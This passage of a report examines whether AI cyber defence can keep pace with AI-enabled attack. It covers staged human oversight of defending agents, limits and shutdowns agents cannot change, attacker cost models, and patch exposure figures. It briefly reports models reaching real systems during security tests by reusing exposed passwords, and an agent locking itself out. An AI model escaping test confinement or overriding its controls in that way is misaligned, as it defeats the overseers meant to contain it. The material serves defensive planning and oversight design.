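At the advice stage, the agent records what it would have done but changes nothing. Staff compare its recommendations with their own decisions and with what they later learn about each alert. Real attacks may be too rare to provide enough cases, so the organisation should also stage some. The tests should include harmless activity that looks suspicious and text planted to mislead the agent.

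Even if none of an agent's n independent recommendations would have done harm, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 faultless recommendations to isolate a laptop, that rate could still be one in a hundred. A company that changes its main firewall rules 20 times a month would need 15 months to collect 300 cases, and by then both the agent and the network would probably have changed. The company may therefore never have enough evidence to let an agent change those rules without approval.

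At the approval stage, the agent prepares an action and a person authorises it. A long list of approvals is useful evidence only if the reviewers are paying attention. The organisation can check this by inserting deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. It should also measure how long approval takes and what intruders achieve in the meantime. If people approve actions within two minutes and intruders gain nothing from the delay, the organisation has little reason to let the agent act without approval.

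At the rollback stage, the agent acts alone, but the action expires or someone can reverse it. One example is the 15-minute block in Ghifiardi's experiments. A person should review such a block before it ends, because otherwise a real intruder can come back.

Before letting a defending agent act without human approval, the organisation should show that it can roll back the agent's changes during an attack, and that it can do so from a separate system in case the agent locks itself out, as alias2-mini did. Automatic checks should confirm that legitimate users can still work after a change, and undo the change if they can't. The tests should include an attacker who triggers false alerts to make the agent disconnect healthy machines.

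The agent also needs limits that it can't change. NCSC's guidance advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features, and recommends a separate identity for each agent, restricted access and an emergency shutdown. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should log and monitor what their agents do.

A defending agent should lose permission to act without human approval when the model, the harness or the network changes substantially, at least until it passes new tests. It should also lose that permission when attackers change their methods, because trained defenders in CAGE 4 suffered much heavier losses against a harsher attacker.

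A UK government policy paper raises the question of who will be accountable if defence comes to rely on autonomous AI. With staged permissions, the organisation can, for each type of action, name a person who authorises it, sets its limits and answers for the results. That person would have to explain why the agent was allowed to isolate laptops, for example, without having to approve each isolation.

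Some actions can't be fully reversed, so a defending agent shouldn't rely on rollback to correct them. Deleting data may destroy the only evidence of how an intruder got in, and shutting down a hospital system can harm patients before anyone restores it. A person should normally make the final decision on such actions. The exception is a system like Kott's military vehicle, where nobody may be reachable in time and doing nothing could be worse. In that case, people have to decide in advance what the agent may destroy and under what conditions.

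## Judging whether defence keeps pace with attack

Whether defensive AI can keep up with offensive AI depends on the defender, the period and the measure used, so a useful answer has to specify all three. A browser maker with its own security team and early access to the best models is far better placed than a hospital whose software is too old to receive updates. The period matters because a defending agent judged fit to isolate laptops this year may face much more capable attackers next year.

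Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. They can measure it by capability (what an AI system can do in a test), resources (what the system needs to do it), adoption (how many attackers and defenders use it) or harm (what victims lose). These measures can change at very different speeds.

Capability and cost have changed quickly, but harm has changed less. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin reported. Defenders may have been keeping pace, attackers may have been slow to adopt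 the new models, or victims may not have noticed the attacks, and a capability test can't show which explanation is right.

### The case that AI favours attackers

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter et al., 2025) argues that AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in the short term. The argument is based on economics, an asymmetry between the two sides, and what the paper calls equivalence classes.

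Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the paper, explains equivalence classes in the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025). A technology that helps defenders at one stage often helps attackers at the corresponding stage. For example, a model that finds flaws in a program is useful to both the program's developer and an attacker. If AI helped both sides equally, the balance would not change, so the claim that AI favours attackers depends on the other two arguments.

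An attacker needs only one attack that works, while defenders have to fix every flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has 50 exploitable flaws and its developers have a 95 percent chance of correctly repairing each one. The chance that they repair all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. This is a strong argument that attackers have the advantage in getting into a network. It is weaker once they are inside, because each further step gives a watchful defender another chance to catch them.

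The economic argument is that failed attacks cost little. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe an attacker who wants the most profit from many victims and doesn't mind failing against most of them. An attack pays on average when

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at a median cost of $168. If an attempt on a real company cost the same and one in 100 succeeded, the attacker would break even by earning $16,800 per success. With a human specialist who cost $20,000 per attempt and succeeded equally often, the attacker would have to earn $2 million per success. Cheap agents could therefore make it profitable to attack many organisations that were not worth a specialist's time.

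*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, adds that the rising cost of running the most advanced models could favour attackers. An attacker can spend the money on one promising target, while a defender has to check a whole network. But costs can also fall quickly, which can benefit defenders too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 39 percent of GPT-6 Astra's.

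Repairs also spread slowly, taking an average of 471 days in hospitals, according to Song. Even state-linked intruders often use flaws that organisations have been slow to patch, according to the NCSC's latest Annual Review, covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

### The case for defenders

The same Annual Review concludes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" as AI changes cybersecurity. Defenders own or run the network, so they can install monitoring, change how the network works and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Attackers have to work most of this out from outside. Software developers have a similar advantage because they can read their own source code and test a program before anyone else has a copy.

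Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw it repairs. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites earlier research which found that exploits for flaws unknown to the software's developer stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Repairing them could disable exploits that attackers had been saving, although nobody has disclosed how many of the 271 were serious.

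Tuncdogan thinks the greatest danger comes during the transition, before defenders adopt the new tools. People had similar worries in the 2000s about hacking tools such as Metasploit and sqlmap. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, and the tools became part of ordinary security testing. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because those tools needed a skilled operator, whereas Zhuo and colleagues point out that AI agents can adapt to unfamiliar systems and find new ways in with little human guidance.

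Defenders could get through the transition more safely if they had the best models first. AISI reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the most advanced ones. According to KBY Technologies, NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027. Until then, developers of the leading models can try to block misuse while helping defenders, but defenders' head start would shrink if attackers stole access or got around the safeguards.

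A head start of four to six months is probably long enough for a browser maker that can send updates to its users within days, but not for a hospital that takes 471 days to install a patch. Even if defenders found a flaw and released a patch at the start of that period, the hospital would still be vulnerable for nine to twelve months after open models caught up.

Early access also makes defenders dependent on a few companies. The RUSI commentary warns that a provider's prices, safety rules or export controls could cut off access, and that defenders may have to share sensitive source code with the provider. It recommends using the best commercial models for less sensitive work and locally run models for the rest.

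Chismon's warning that AI helps attackers more is mainly about the short term, so it need not contradict NCSC's confidence in defenders. The Annual Review says defenders have an advantage in principle, but will need investment and disciplined adoption to realise it.

### Should defenders build attacking agents?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must build attacking agents of their own. Attackers used to have too few skilled people to tailor attacks to many targets, so they had to choose between a few valuable targets and generic attacks on many, but agents remove that limit. Model developers try to prevent misuse by filtering training data, training models to refuse, blocking harmful outputs and restricting access, but none of this stops an attacker who runs an open model privately. Defenders therefore need to find out for themselves which flaws an agent could exploit, and how.

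Under the proposal, researchers would first build tests that cover whole attacks, then train agents in cyber ranges, where an exploit either works or fails. Finally, they would keep the attacking agents in isolated, audited ranges and use what these agents discover to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

Part of this is already out of date. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues described agents trained to discover unknown flaws as "underexplored". By December, general-purpose models had broken into Zero Energy, which had no planted way in. Defenders who want an attacking agent can now adapt an existing model, so the decision is mostly who should have access and under what controls.

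Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable AI tools by arguing that attackers have often adopted imperfect automation once it made attacks cheaper. Events since then support them, as the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

But the same NCSC warning supports a more serious objection, that attackers can use tools built for defence. Many of the attacks used harnesses designed for red teams. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

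Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such capabilities away from real attackers would be even harder than developing them. They suggest strict access controls, although they also argue that these fail once models leak or others reproduce them. Confinement could still delay misuse, but only if it works in practice. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

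Another objection is that attacking agents find flaws, and many defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair. In the paired tests by Heldt and colleagues, two of the three systems were also better at exploiting known flaws than at repairing them. The proposal therefore makes most sense for organisations that can act on the results. An attacking agent could be very useful for trying to get around a new patch before its release, but probably not for adding 500 reports to a neglected list.

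### Measuring defence by the cost it adds

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose measuring both attack and defence by how they change the attacker's costs. By this measure, AI helps attackers more when it makes a difficult stage of an attack much cheaper, and a defence is more effective when it makes a stage more expensive.

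The framework divides an attack into seven stages. To find out which stages cost the most, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed that a specialist of median skill at Google would do the work without AI. The researchers priced the working time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources.

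| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Builds the exploit or malware | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses it to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Creates a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the malware remotely | 6% | 3 |
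| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 18% | 5 |

These are rough estimates by at most two experts per attack. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the last stage's share from 11 to 18 percent.

The shares are still useful for working out how much a change at one stage affects the total cost of an attack. Suppose an attack costs 100 units, divided as in the table, and AI cuts the cost of weaponisation by 90 percent, from 36 units to 3.6. The total falls to 67.6 units, a saving of only about a third.

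The change also affects which defences are worthwhile. Doubling the cost of weaponisation would have added 36 units to the attacker's total before, but now adds only 3.6. Doubling the cost of reconnaissance still adds 19 units, or 28 percent of the new total. If AI has mainly made exploits cheaper, hiding services from the internet may therefore do more good than making exploits harder to write.

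Adding up the stages works less well for mass attacks. An attacker can write an exploit once and use it against 1,000 victims, so its cost per victim is tiny even without AI. The stages the attacker has to repeat for each victim, such as searching a network for valuable data, matter much more, and agents could make those cheaper too.

Higher costs also deter some attackers less than others. A defence that makes an attack 28 percent more expensive might persuade a criminal to choose another target, but a state that wants to damage a particular power grid may accept the extra cost. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

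Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using the framework to compare defences, but their test results cover only attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40 percent of the time on tasks that involved avoiding detection and identification, and 6 percent of the time on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on exploiting flaws than on evasion. The challenges were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but defenders shouldn't assume that AI will keep helping attackers most at the same stage of an attack.

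### Backlogs and exposure times

Defenders can also measure whether they fix flaws as fast as people find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools find 100 flaws a week in a group of programs and the developers fix 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week, or 520 over 26 weeks. If better tools then double both figures, the developers will still fix 80 percent of the flaws found, but the backlog will grow by 1,040 over the next 26 weeks.

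A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean that software is becoming less safe, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. The developers removed 2,080 flaws in the first 26 weeks, so their programs have fewer flaws than before unless they introduced at least as many new ones. The 520 unrepaired flaws are dangerous mainly if attackers can find them too, which is more likely when both sides have similar tools.

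Repairing a flaw in the source code doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Counting from the day the patch comes out, an organisation's exposure is

exposure = days until it installs the patch − days until a working exploit appears

or zero if this is negative. An organisation that takes 14 days to install patches has no exposure if exploits take 30 days to appear. If they appear after 3 days, it is exposed for 11 days, although its own performance hasn't changed.

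| Time to install the patch | Exposure if exploits take 30 days | Exposure if exploits take 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 0 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 57 days |
| 471 days | 441 days | 468 days |

Faster exploits make the biggest difference to organisations that used to patch quickly enough. A hospital that takes 471 days to patch was already exposed for over a year, so faster exploits increase its exposure by only 6 percent. AI threatens that hospital more by making attacks cheaper, which raises the chance that someone will attack while it is exposed.

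A 3-day figure is plausible, since the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days by 2025, according to ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk*. NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, but this leaves less time to check that a patch won't break anything. The number of patches is also rising. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned organisations to prepare for fixes to decades of neglected flaws. Even immediate patching can't prevent attacks that exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

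### What the 2026 figures can tell us

By mid-November 2026, databases had recorded more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

If the number of flaws doubles, a stable share of 1.4 percent means that twice as many are exploited, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The share for 2026 may also rise as attackers get to flaws that were disclosed late in the year. But twice as many exploited flaws doesn't necessarily mean twice as much harm, because one flaw in a popular program can do more damage than hundreds in obscure ones, and the figures don't show how many victims each exploit had.

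Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI resembles an extreme case of the backlog example. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of these entries were therefore marked as fixed.

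The real fix rate could be higher. Some reports may have been only days old at the time of the count, and maintainers may have repaired flaws before anyone updated the ledger. A more informative measure would be how many of the flaws reported in one month were fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days. Still, a gap this large suggests that many maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 went better for defenders. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, and that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, according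 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. A working exploit therefore existed within five days of the patch, so a website that took 14 days to update would have been exposed for at least nine days.

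The emergency shows that defenders with AI can find a serious flaw and get a patch out before widespread attacks begin. It doesn't show how many sites installed the patch in time, and five days is too short to rule out unnoticed break-ins. Restricting access to major websites also did some harm, even if no attacker reached them.

In the year to the end of August 2026, NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to its Annual Review (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. This suggests that ordinary security measures still matter a great deal, but the figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

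Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm. One attack in 2025 cost Jaguar Land Rover about £196 million directly, and NCSC says it contributed to weak national growth that quarter. Counts can also give very different impressions. The review gives 80 nationally significant incidents in a year, while NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has spoken of 200 state-linked attacks on critical infrastructure in five months. Both figures can be correct if they count different things.

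The finding that record patching had not brought a comparable rise in attacks dates from 22 September. In early November, NCSC was still saying that experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Two months after the September finding, it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it has not quantified. These reports are compatible, because attackers could be switching to AI without carrying out many more attacks overall.

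The September finding is therefore weak evidence that defence was keeping pace. A delay of a few months between new capabilities and their use by criminals would explain it at least as well. Martin's November article is somewhat more encouraging for defenders. It reports that the new attacking agents are easy to detect. NCSC says that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, but that later tools may be harder to detect.

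The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" usually means a probability of about 80 to 90 percent. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

The agency's previous forecast, which looked ahead to 2027, has held up well so far. NCSC predicted that the most significant development would be AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and exploits, and the 2026 figures fit this. But neither forecast covers the offence-defence balance, since a single ransomware attack would make the new one correct even if defenders had stopped a thousand others.

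### Who is left behind

An average can hide the organisations in the most danger. Suppose that 90 large firms each take 14 days to install a patch, ten small organisations each take 60, and exploits appear after 3 days. The average exposure, from exploit to patch, is 15.6 days. If the large firms then use AI to cut their time to 2 days, the average falls to 5.7 days. By that measure, defence has improved by almost two thirds, but the ten small organisations are still exposed for 57 days, and attackers now have fewer easy targets.

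When large developers release patches quickly, organisations that are slow to install them can end up worse off, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In 2025, the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that couldn't. After the Zero Energy results, it wrote that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

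Defenders would benefit from sharing what they learn. The simulations by Bashir and colleagues and by Li and Liao reached opposite conclusions partly because only one let defenders learn from each other. Britain has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the country's critical infrastructure and economy. The centre should help organisations that can't afford to search for themselves, but someone will still have to make and install the fixes.

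Some old systems can't be fixed because their suppliers no longer produce patches. The NCSC advises replacing these systems or disconnecting them from the internet, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside. A hospital whose scanner depends on such a system might have to spend a lot of money or treat fewer patients. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which would move some of that cost to the companies best able to prevent the flaws.
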